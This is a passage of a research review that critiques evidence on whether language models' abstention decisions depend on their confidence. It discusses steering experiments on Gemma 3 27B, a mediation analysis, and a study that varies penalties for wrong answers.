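Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, to argue that steering worked mainly by changing confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to this route. Their intermediate variable, however, is the change in the same margin:

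$$M = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}$$

With greedy decoding, the model abstains when $m_{\text{steered}}$ is negative. If the unsteered margin is 0.12, the model abstains whenever the change $M$ is below −0.12, whatever caused it. A vector that only made the token "5" more likely would also seem to work through confidence, so the 67% is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

The extra abstentions also replaced about as many correct answers as wrong ones. As steering went from the strongest push towards high confidence to the strongest towards low confidence, the share of questions answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, while accuracy on the answered questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. On 500 questions, that is about 150 fewer correct answers and 147 fewer wrong ones. This fits the paper's account, since Gemma's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was correct (AUROC 0.63),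 but a direct push towards the fifth option might produce the same result.

In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o's abstentions depended about equally on that threshold and on its confidence from the first round. But it didn't follow the rule exactly, since it still abstained about half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%.

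In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer and reached a less favourable conclusion. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and an abstention scores 0, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 90% for $c = 9$. The frontier models they tested almost never abstained, even when the penalty made frequent abstention the best policy.

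The two findings can both be true, because a model's confidence may affect whether it abstains even if the model doesn't raise its confidence threshold for answering when mistakes carry a larger penalty. The PopQA experiment can't establish how large a role confidence plays, because its direction comes mostly from abstentions. The steering in Gemma 3 27B is more relevant evidence, but it shows that steering along a direction can change whether the model abstains, not that the model's ordinary decisions depend on that direction.
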